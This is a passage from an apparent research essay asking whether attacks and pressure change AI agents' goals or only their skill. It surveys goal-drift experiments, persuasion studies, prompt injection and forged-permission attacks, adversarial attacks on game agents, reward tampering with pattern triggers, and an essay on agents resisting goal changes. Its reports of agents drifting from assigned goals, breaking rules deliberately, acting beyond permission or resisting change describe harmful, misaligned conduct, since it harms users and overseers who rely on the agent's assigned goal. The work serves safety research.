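GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal, even without any pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but it kept more of its old ones the longer the first phase lasted. Its purchases suggest that it had adopted the right goal but was carrying it out incompletely.

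At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. When they combined switching with pressure, GPT-4o mini named something close to the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers are consistent with a changed goal, but the model had all its earlier trades in its context, so it might have inferred the goal from them, as an outside observer would.

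To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length. This produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random text. Drift rose with the amount of random text, which suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour, although most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that only copied random text would make no trades and get the maximum drift score, so an agent can get that score without having a new goal.

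In the final experiment, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's runs, while Claude, continuing GPT-4o mini's, for the first time made purchases that went against its goal.

### Continuing another model's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeats the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It uses a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. With S the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M the money in the other stocks and B the total budget, drift at a given step is

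0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

This gives 0 when all the money is in suitable stocks, 0.5 when it is split evenly, and 1 when it is all in unsuitable ones.

Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions. The system prompt was more explicit than the ones in the original study, but GPT-4o mini drifted even with this prompt, so the newer models' better results aren't due to the prompt alone.

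The researchers then gave other models one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered completely. Qwen3-235B had resisted the same kind of pressure when it ran the simulation from the start, so the inherited record must have made the difference. That record included both bad trades and messages approving of the fund's new direction, which the simulation sends to agents that drift.

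In a published transcript, Qwen3-235B describes a renewable-energy stock as central to the fund's commitment to sustainability. It therefore seems to have adopted GPT-4o mini's reasons as well as its trades, as we would expect if its operative goal had changed. By contrast, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified profit as the goal but had trouble pursuing it.

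Most models failed in that second way when they took over from GPT-4o mini after a goal switch that followed a 32-quarter first phase. They invested new money in profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. *Inherited Goal Drift* counts this as drift because the system prompt told them to use the whole budget. But the assigned goal still explains their purchases, so keeping the old stocks looks more like a failure to carry out the goal. In a similar run without a handover, Qwen3-235B identified two stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

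A model's record of its own past actions can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one transcript it said it had been doing the opposite of its mandate. Emails and news in the second phase favoured profit, but the models that failed had resisted equivalent pressure in the first phase. An agent can therefore keep pursuing an old goal after being assigned a new one, even if nobody has persuaded it to.

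### Obedience is not resistance to drift

Whether a model follows the system prompt over the user in an open conflict is a poor predictor of whether it will resist drift. To test for a link, the researchers gave agents a system prompt that demanded profit, followed by a user message that demanded low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most likely to inherit drift, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had readily switched goals when the system prompt changed.

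The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent received messages about deaths and bad publicity as pressure to treat the sickest first. The researchers measured drift as the proportion of possible ordering mistakes that the agent made.

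Most newer models kept to the insurance rule under pressure. They also recovered better than in the trading simulation when they continued a run by GPT-4o mini. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after a run with pressure. It and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a run with a goal switch. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio, but the two simulations also differed in length and in the values at stake.

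A low drift score in this hospital means the agent left dying patients waiting behind insured ones. The score measures how closely the agent keeps to its assigned goal, so some drift may be an improvement. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators have no agreed criterion for distinguishing drift from proper adaptation when an agent changes its priorities after new intelligence.

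### Arguments that match a model's values

Persuasion may be easier when it pushes a model towards something its training already favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests in random order. One rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments in favour of checking again, some written as friendly advice and others as official notices.

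GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It mostly followed the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke either rule, but like GPT-5 mini it drifted towards privacy when comments argued against a rule that required raw user records. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction, breaking a privacy rule to make the data more useful.

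The researchers tried to separate deliberate violations from mistakes. A program checked the code for violations, and a language model looked for cases where the agent had explicitly planned them. For GPT-5 mini and the login rule, both measures rose from 0% to 100%. In another test without persuasive comments, the program found increasing violations, but the language model did not classify them as planned, so the agents may have broken the rule by mistake.

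GPT-5 mini's planned violations show that it had stopped treating the rule as binding. It was still building the software its user had asked for, so only part of its assignment had changed. It may have believed the comments came from colleagues with the authority to change the rule. Because the comments stayed in the code throughout, the rising rate could reflect either a lasting change or obedience to the accumulating comments.

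Someone could use gradual pressure like this on purpose. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes an attack on a shopping agent that should choose cheap products. The attacker plants text promoting other priorities, such as particular brands, in product descriptions and search results. Each passage looks harmless, but together they are meant to change the agent's goal.

### Opinions that change as the context grows

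Persuasion can also change a model's opinions without changing its assigned task. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. Another model then argued with the tested models for up to ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the questions. They also had the tested models choose actions that implied a view.

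When the other model relied on relevant information, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases and its actions in 43.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 27.2% and 37.8%, so its actions changed more often than its stated views. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing throughout the conversation. An experiment that measures only stated views could therefore miss changes in a model's actions.

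Grok 4 changed its stated view on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts, without anyone arguing with it. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the effect, so the texts' overall slant may matter more than any particular fact in them.

The beliefs that changed were about the subject under discussion, and the later actions concerned the same subject. An assistant that changes its mind about gun control can still book its user's flights as before. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately and did not test how long they lasted.

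### Persuasion followed by an unrelated task

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion on one topic affects work on another. They asked an agent for its view on a subject such as university tenure, gave it an argument for the opposite view, and had it restate that view in its own words. The agent then wrote code or did web research on something unrelated. In a control condition, the agent followed the same steps with neutral text. In another, it started the task with no prior conversation.

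The persuaded agents spent 56% longer on web research than those in the neutral condition and visited 16.3% more domains. The third condition makes these results look much less dramatic:

| Average per task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |

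On most measures, the agents that received an argument behaved much like agents that had no conversation. The neutral conversation changed behaviour most. Jeong and colleagues use it as the main comparison because it matches the persuasive one in structure, but a neutral conversation can evidently affect behaviour too.

Receiving the argument also affected web activity more than accepting it did. Web activity rose whether or not the agent changed its view, although with one type of argument, persuaded agents searched more than unpersuaded ones (5.3 searches against 3.3).

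In a separate test, the researchers measured each agent's susceptibility, meaning how often it changed its view and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions. The main model, GPT-4.1 nano, did so 51.5% of the time without a persuasive tactic and 63% to 69% of the time with one. Llama 3.1 8B did so 86.7% of the time without a tactic and less often with one. Much of what looks like persuasion in these small models is therefore instability or a readiness to agree. Susceptibility did not reliably predict how much an agent's later work changed, which is less surprising if it mostly reflects that instability.

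Even a real effect on research time would not show that an agent has a new goal. An agent that searches for longer is still researching the topic its user chose, so the change is in its working style. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports similar changes in long coding sessions, mainly in models' tone and how they present themselves. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably reverse these changes. Style changes can therefore persist too, and an experimenter who tested only for persistence could mistake them for a new goal.

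### What would separate the two

The best evidence for a changed operative goal is that GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B kept favouring low emissions in the trading simulation, even as the available stocks varied, and gave reasons that fitted the new goal. This is hard to explain as a series of unrelated slips. The emergency-room recoveries are evidence against a changed goal, since most models returned to the assigned goal even with a record of drift in their context. Jeong's agents also kept to their assigned tasks after changing their opinions, which suggests that the persuasion did not change their goals.

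A better experiment would stop the persuasion and then give the agent a new kind of choice. In the trading simulation, researchers could stop the emails and ask the agent to vote on company policies, some good for profits and others for the climate. The agent would have no earlier votes to copy, so consistently voting for the climate would be much better evidence of a new goal than buying more of the same stocks.

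The experiment would also need a control group of agents whose user openly orders the same purchases for a while and then restores the profit goal. If only the persuaded agents later voted for the climate, the purchases alone could not explain those votes. A third group, given only a neutral conversation, would show how much extra text of any kind changes an agent's behaviour. The experimenters would first have to check that every agent can pursue either goal when told to, because an agent that forgets to sell its old stocks can appear to be still pursuing its old goal.

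Researchers could then edit the context. If deleting the persuasive emails restores the assigned goal, the agent was still responding to them. If the assigned goal returns only after the trades are deleted, the agent was imitating its own earlier trades. The new goal might also survive both deletions because the agent had written it into its notes as a description of its job. That would be strong evidence that persuasion had changed the operative goal, even though deleting the notes as well would return the frozen model to its assigned goal.

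## How to tell a failure of skill from a change of goal

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them, because a situation is new to them. Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of such failure. In a capability generalisation failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level showed goal misgeneralisation. If it had got stuck or run into an enemy, that would have been a capability failure.

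This distinction concerns unfamiliar situations, not attackers. The researchers moved the coin, but no opponent searched for the position that would do the most harm. An attack can be seen as a special case in which someone picks the unfamiliar situation because the agent fails in it.

### Purposeful and purposeless failure

The formal definition compares two explanations of τ, the record of what happened. One is that the policy was pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it was a "device", a policy d that produces actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation gets an average over all its candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

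p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new situation but a goal still explains its behaviour better than no goal does, meaning that p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small maze. One policy reliably walked to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the first policy was pursuing a goal, but only 6.7% for the second. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and does not naturally fit systems with several agents. The second limitation is serious here because an attack always involves at least one other party.

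KataGo's losses to the adversary are also hard to classify. It played purposefully on most of the board, so treating it as pursuing a goal would probably explain its moves better than treating it as a device. Read literally, the definition might then count these losses as goal misgeneralisation, with some odd goal such as winning on a board where nobody can capture a ring. *Goal Misgeneralization* adds the helpful condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. KataGo could not find the winning moves with its usual search, which points to a failure of skill. However, the paper provisionally counts an agent as capable if it needs only a little tuning, so the classification depends on how much tuning counts as "a little".

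The same agent can fail in both ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The agent could observe these penalties, so it had evidence that the bot was wrong. Either following the bot had become its goal, or it had never learned to use that evidence.

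### One payment, three explanations

Suppose an assistant receives a request for money. Paying is worth +100 to its user if the request is genuine and −1,000 if it is fraudulent, and withholding the money is worth 0. If p is the probability that the request is genuine, the expected value of paying is

100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p − 1,000

This is positive only if p is greater than 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. Suppose that the true probability is 0.5. Paying then has an expected value of −450, and the assistant should withhold the money. It pays anyway. There are at least three possible explanations:

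- A careless agent believes that p is 0.5 and wants what is best for its user, but it makes a mistake in its arithmetic. It works out half of 1,000 as 5 and gets 50 − 5 = +45.
- A misled agent calculates correctly and wants what is best for its user, but a message has raised its estimate of p to 0.95. It gets 95 − 50 = +45.
- A converted agent calculates correctly and believes that p is 0.5, but a message has changed what it values. It now scores a payment to the sender at +100 whether or not the request is genuine.

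The careless agent lacks skill, and the converted agent has a new goal. The misled agent has the skill and its original goal but holds a false belief about the request. All three make the same payment, and their users lose the same amount. Even a log of the agents' expected values would not distinguish the careless agent from the misled one, because both calculated +45.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

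Watching the agent for longer would not solve the problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that tries to learn what people want by observing them. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner f, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

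π = f(R)

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. Another construction reverses both the goal and the way moves are chosen. If KataGo aims to win and picks the moves it considers best for winning, it plays identically to a program that aims to lose and picks the moves it considers worst for losing. Observing more games can't distinguish these descriptions, because both predict the same move in every position. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, even an observer who knows the complete policy can't identify the goal.

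When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner that just follows π, paired with no wants at all, takes hardly more code than π itself. So does a planner that maximises a reward for doing whatever π does. The reversed description adds little more than a pair of minus signs. A description that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or how it tends to go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply.

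A critic could object that if someone's behaviour really does come from particular wants and biases, the shortest program for it might have to include them, even if that makes it complicated. The argument against relying on simplicity also seems to apply to physics, where a "law" that lists every event would fit all the data, yet physicists don't usually give up on simplicity for that reason. This objection has some force against the claim that simplicity favours descriptions without real wants. It has much less force against the reversed description, which contains the same wants and biases with their signs changed. A double negative would make no difference to predictions in physics, but someone who wants to help an agent achieve its goal needs to know which sign is right.

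Another reply is to accept the result and look for modest assumptions that get around it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We wouldn't conclude that the student wanted to miss it, because we know people underestimate how long work takes. An observer without that knowledge might try to learn the student's biases along with the goal.

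The researchers first assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the reversed description, so they add one of two further assumptions: the agent is close to optimal, or the observer already knows its goal in some of the tasks. They tested both approaches on simulated agents navigating a small grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network they used to imitate the agents' planning introduced errors that far outweighed this benefit.

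Telling the two apart should be easier for AI agents than for people, because developers know more about an agent than its behaviour. KataGo's search is coded to favour moves with a high V, and its training fitted V to the results of games, so calling V an estimated chance of winning is a well-supported interpretation. A language model has no component that plays the same role, but its assigned goal is usually available in writing, and its developers can watch it work when nobody is interfering. If an assistant has paid genuine invoices and refused fake ones for a year, it is reasonable to assume at first that it was trying to do its job and was fairly good at it.

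### Four tests

With assumptions like these, the three explanations of the payment predict different responses to a change in the agent's situation:

| What the researcher changes | Careless agent | Misled agent | Converted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the false belief: a trusted source reports that p is 0.5 | Pays | Withholds | Pays |
| Allows more computation: the agent rechecks its arithmetic | Withholds | Pays | Pays |
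| Removes the attacker's signal: the request remains, without the persuasive claims | Pays | Withholds | Withholds, unless it has saved the new goal elsewhere |
| Changes what serves the supposed new goal: the agent can pay the same request twice | Pays once | Pays once | Pays twice |

The table assumes that the message did not cause the careless agent's mistake. If the attacker did cause it, for instance with confusing figures, removing those figures should also stop the payment.

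Removing the persuasive claims may stop both the misled agent and the converted one, so this test shows only that the claims mattered. Correcting the belief that the request is genuine is more informative, because a converted agent already knows the request may be fraudulent and is willing to pay anyway. Giving the agent a chance to pay twice also separates the two. A second payment would lose the user money even if the request were genuine, so believing the sender is not a reason to make it.

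This last test is related to the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

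A researcher can apply this definition by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of their agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did stop heading for the end. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

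The equivalent for the converted agent would be to tell it that somebody else has already paid the sender. But a misled agent might also stop then, because it would conclude that its user no longer owed anything. Giving the agent a chance to pay twice avoids this ambiguity.

The test itself can also change the agent. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. GPT-4 may have recognised what it was translating only when the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation is more plausible than the face-value interpretation, that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user and stopped because there was nothing left to teach.

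A warning about fraud could have the side effect of making an agent more cautious about every payment. To check for this, a researcher could give the same warning before a payment request that the user has personally confirmed. If the warning has only corrected the agent's estimate of how likely unconfirmed requests are to be fraudulent, the agent should still make the payment.

### Testing KataGo

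Two of the tests already have results for KataGo. Extra search often led it to a winning move, which suggests that its goal was still to win. KataGo sometimes failed even after a billion visits, but this is weak evidence of a different goal, because the search may have been too short. Breaking the ring, which removes the attacker's signal, often removed the error too. Masking likewise helped a simulated robot runner recover.

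We can't tell KataGo that its ring of stones is in danger, but its search can reveal the danger by following a line of play to the end of the game. In Go, more computation can therefore also correct a false belief.

The remaining test starts with a hypothesis about the new goal, such as that KataGo has come to value rings for their own sake. A researcher could set up positions in which KataGo can clearly win by giving up a ring. If it gave up the ring, the hypothesis would be wrong.

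KataGo's confident predictions that it will win also suggest that it is trying to win, but an agent's estimates can be a poor guide to what it pursues. The coin agent had one component that chose its actions and another that estimated how well it was doing. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the estimates were highest at the wall, yet the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs that got that far. The two components had apparently learned different goals. This is less of a concern for KataGo, because its search uses the predictions directly to choose moves.

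### Testing the email assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an experiment that comes close to removing the attacker's signal. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed authority for the assistant to act, for instance by citing a company policy. In the other, it was an ordinary request, which sometimes mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. The assistant ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. These are the shares of emails to which it sent a reply:

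| What the user allowed | With the claim of authority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising only | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Replying | 97.7% | 97.3% |

Removing the false claim of authority reduced unauthorised replies by only about four percentage points, so the claim explains little of this assistant's behaviour. The assistant mostly failed to respect the limits of its task, which makes it more like the careless agent than the misled or converted one. The user's instructions still had a large effect on it. The test is imperfect because some of the emails without the claim still invited a reply.

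The forged-permission attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look like they caused mistakes rather than changes of goal. In the staff-training scenario, the assistant confirmed attendance only when the forged permission specifically covered doing so. An assistant whose goal had changed would have had no reason to stay within the permission. The assistant was trying to do what the department head wanted, but it was wrong about what she had said.

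More computation would not have corrected a mistake about who wrote the permission. The natural next step would be to repeat the successful attack with a trusted notice that the department head never wrote the permission. If the assistant then sent nothing, that would show it had been misled. If it still sent the confirmation, its behavior would need a different explanation, such as carelessness or a new goal.

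### Visible facts and uncheckable claims

KataGo wrongly estimates that its stones are safe, just as the misled assistant wrongly estimates that the request is genuine. But KataGo's error is a failure of skill, because it could have worked out the truth from the board, whereas the assistant did not have the information to tell that the request was not genuine.

Both players in Go can see the whole board, and the rules determine everything that can follow. A perfect player with the same information as KataGo would have saved the ring. KataGo's loss is therefore entirely a failure of skill, even though no practical amount of search would always have prevented it.

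A perfect reasoner in the assistant's place might still get it wrong, because whether the request is genuine depends on facts outside its context. The best estimate it can make after reading the message is

P(genuine | message) = P(genuine) × P(message | genuine) / P(message)

Suppose that fraudsters have learned to write exactly the messages that genuine senders write, and just as often. The message then carries no information about whether the request is genuine, so the estimate doesn't change. If half of all requests are genuine, a perfect reasoner withholds every payment. It never loses money to fraud, but it misses a gain of 100 on half the requests, or 50 per request on average. If 99% are genuine, it pays them all. It loses 1,000 on every fraudulent request but still gains 89 per request on average. Both policies are the best possible for a reasoner that can't tell which requests are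 fraudulent.

An assistant can sometimes get more evidence, for example by asking its user. In the payment example, a reliable check would be worth up to 50 per request if half the requests were genuine, and up to 10 if 99% were. An agent that could make an easy check and doesn't is making a mistake of its own. Many of the agents in SEA made this mistake when they sent money without contacting the user's family. When every relative is unreachable or an accomplice confirms the story, the agent may have no mistake left to correct. A poker program that can't see its opponent's cards is in much the same position as the assistant, so the contrast is not really between games and language.

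This matters for attacks that people call goal hijacking. The email assistant took on a task its user had not given it, and in that sense its operative goal changed. But it did so because it believed its user wanted the task done. Its broader aim of serving the user still explains why it checked the permission and acted when the permission seemed sufficient. If many injections work through such false beliefs, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, much so-called goal hijacking changes the agent's task but not its aim of serving the user.

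For any harmful action, we can invent a false belief under which the agent meant well, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A claim that the agent acted on a false belief therefore needs to be tested, most directly by correcting the supposed belief.

The investment experiments suggest that goal drift can be a failure of skill in one model and a change of goal in another. Many of the agents acting as fund managers had probably misunderstood what their job included, since a more explicit system prompt nearly stopped their drift. Qwen3-235B is more likely to have changed its goal, because it continued another model's drift despite an explicit prompt.

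Arguments are the hardest case because they need not contain anything false. The argument that worked on the conference organiser's target also relied on claims that the assistant could not check, so it does not show whether the assistant's skill failed or its goal changed. An argument that worked without such claims would be much stronger evidence of a change of goal, because there would be no false belief to correct.

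## Redirected game agents and degraded language-model agents

Attackers with the right access can redirect a game agent as well as degrade it, and a language-model agent can fail badly while it keeps its assigned goal. An argument made up entirely of true statements could in principle change a language-model agent's goal, but no argument could change KataGo's.

### Why nobody can argue with KataGo

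An opponent's moves provide KataGo with information about where the stones are. KataGo has no input for reasons to prefer another outcome to winning, and its search has no step that could weigh such reasons. The closest input is the one for the game's rules, which affects what counts as a win. The operator sets this input, which specifies the rules without giving reasons for choosing them.

A more capable agent might understand a proposal to change its goal and still refuse. The AI researcher Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that sufficiently powerful systems will usually protect their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. An agent with utility function U judges a proposed replacement U′ by U, because U is all it has to judge with. It accepts only if

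E[U | adopt U′] > E[U | keep U]

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess, or 500 if it divides its time. It values only chess, so it refuses the change. But if its owner will otherwise switch it off, it should accept, because it would then play 500 games instead of none.

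An attacker could exploit this exception by lying about the shutdown. The lie would give the robot a false belief about the world, but the robot would end up with a new goal. Classifying attacks by what the false belief is about therefore works less well for agents that can rewrite their own goals.

KataGo is safe from persuasion for the simpler reason that it cannot consider changes to itself. Omohundro also describes an agent that has not yet made its goal explicit. It starts out loving books, and a malicious arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. A language-model agent with a loosely worded task is more like this agent than like the chess robot.

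Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, makes the broader claim that for every argument, there is a possible mind that rejects it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that any mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. Someone could build an almost identical system in which the transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment.

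A critic could reply that such a mind is just broken, and that a good argument only has to convince rational minds. That reply is fair for arguments about facts but weaker for arguments about goals, because two agents could agree on every consequence of a move while one wants to win and the other wants to lose.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that every argument fails on some possible mind, a particular agent may still fall for one, and an attacker needs only one that works.

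A language-model agent receives its task as text, which helps safety because people can read and correct the task. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini whose title states that language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. However, strangers can also write text that the agent may treat as part of its task.

### Steering a game agent through what it sees

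*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes two attacks that slightly alter the images an Atari-playing agent receives. One is meant to lower the agent's score, and the other to lead it to a state the attacker chose.

To lower the score, the attackers altered an image only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. In Pong, this happens when the ball is about to pass the paddle. On average, altering a quarter of the images lowered the score as much as altering all of them.

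Steering the agent to a chosen target takes more planning. The attacker first trains a model to predict the future image that a sequence of actions would produce. The attacker then samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, and samples again around those. Next, the attacker alters the current image so that the agent prefers the first action of the best sequence. After the agent acts, the attacker plans again from the new state.

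The attack worked more than 70% of the time over 40 steps in three of five games. It worked less well in the other two, where randomly appearing enemies made the future hard to predict. The targets were states that random actions had reached from the same starting point, so the result shows that an attacker can steer these agents, but not that it can steer them into any harmful state it chooses.

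*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) replaces the step-by-step planning with a second network, g, which adds a small change g(x) to each image x. The victim's network f then acts on x + g(x). The attacker trains g with its own reward. In Pong, the attack got the agent to aim for the central fifth of its opponent's score line.

Neither attack changed the agent's objective or weights. The agent chose the actions its training had taught it to choose for the images it received. Someone who watched only the game would say that the Pong agent's goal was to hit the centre, but someone who also saw the altered images could explain the same actions by the original goal. The new goal belongs to the agent and the image alteration together, and if the attacker stopped altering the images, the agent should go back to playing for points.

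These attacks need unusual access. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey, notes that the attack with a second network requires the attacker to know the agent's internals and intercept its observations. With that access, an attacker can redirect an agent by nearly the same method used to degrade it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) explains that attackers usually train networks like g on the opposite of the victim's reward, but could use any other reward.

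Ordinary moves can steer an agent too, as when KataGo's opponent got it to build a ring.

### Changing the objective itself

Tampering with rewards during training can give an agent a different objective. Suppose someone secretly reverses the result of each training game with probability q, so that a win scores −1 and a loss +1. The average reward for winning is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

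and the average reward for losing is the negative of this. If q is 0.3, a win still earns 0.4 on average and a loss −0.4. Winning remains the best policy, but the noise makes it harder to learn, so the attacker has mainly damaged the agent's skill. If q is 0.7, the signs switch and the agent learns to lose. Freezing the weights then preserves the attacker's objective.

A subtler attacker could reverse results only in games that contain a particular pattern of stones. The agent would play normally until an opponent created that pattern. This does change the agent's objective, but not by persuasion, because the agent never had the intended objective in those positions.

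Other agents take their goal as an input. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to drive to whatever coordinates it receives. Someone who swaps the coordinates redirects the robot immediately, and it uses all its skill to reach the wrong shelf. Its training objective is still to reach the given coordinates, but its operative goal for this trip is no longer the one its operator assigned. The robot still can't consider reasons for preferring one shelf to another, so a goal input doesn't make an agent open to argument.

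Edits to a network's activations are harder to classify. Suppose a network guides a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, and a few of its units respond to where the cheese is. If someone forces those units to respond as if the cheese were in an empty corner, the mouse may go there. It may still be seeking the cheese but have a false belief about where it is. Even if it passes the real cheese on the way, its goal may be unchanged, because the edit might have stopped the network from registering the cheese. An attacker who can edit activations could probably replace the whole network, so such edits are more useful for research on goals than for attacks.

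To redirect an agent, an attacker must be able to change the inputs, rewards or text that determine its goal. Someone who controls KataGo's training can do this, but an opponent who only plays against it can't.

### Wasting a language-model agent's effort

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026), a survey of agent security, separates threats that arise from an agent's own flaws, such as poor reasoning or losing track of its context, from threats from an outside adversary. An attacker can combine the two by creating conditions in which a flaw does damage.

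Irrelevant text may be enough to make an agent less competent. Someone who can't persuade Dana's assistant to send out the singers' allergies could still send it hundreds of long emails, and its summary might then leave out the one that matters, even though its goal would still be to summarise Dana's emails. Even harmless text can slow an agent down, as the neutral conversation did in Jeong and colleagues' coding tasks.

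An attacker can also keep an agent busy with a loop, for instance a series of web pages that each promise the missing information on the next page. Suppose each page adds 1,000 tokens to the context, and the model processes the whole context again before each action. After n pages it has processed

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, which is 55,000 after 10 pages and about 5 million after 100. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation, so the real cost usually grows more slowly. The agent keeps its goal throughout, and a more persistent agent would waste more.

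### Robots that abandon one task without completing another

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured separately how much of the user's task an attack disrupted and how much of the attacker's goal it achieved. GPT-4o-mini controlled robots in a simulated kitchen and had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker tried to get a mug and an egg broken by adding text either to the task or to the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall.

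These are the averages for a single robot, with ten runs in each row:

| Attacker's text | User's task completed | Attacker's actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | not applicable |
| Plain instruction | 73% | 35% |
| Claim that a system override has replaced the task | 0% | 50% |
| False notice that the mug and egg are contaminated | 37% | 65% |
| False report that the fridge is leaking | 0% | 10% |
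| Command in the format of the robot's own actions | 50% | 65% |

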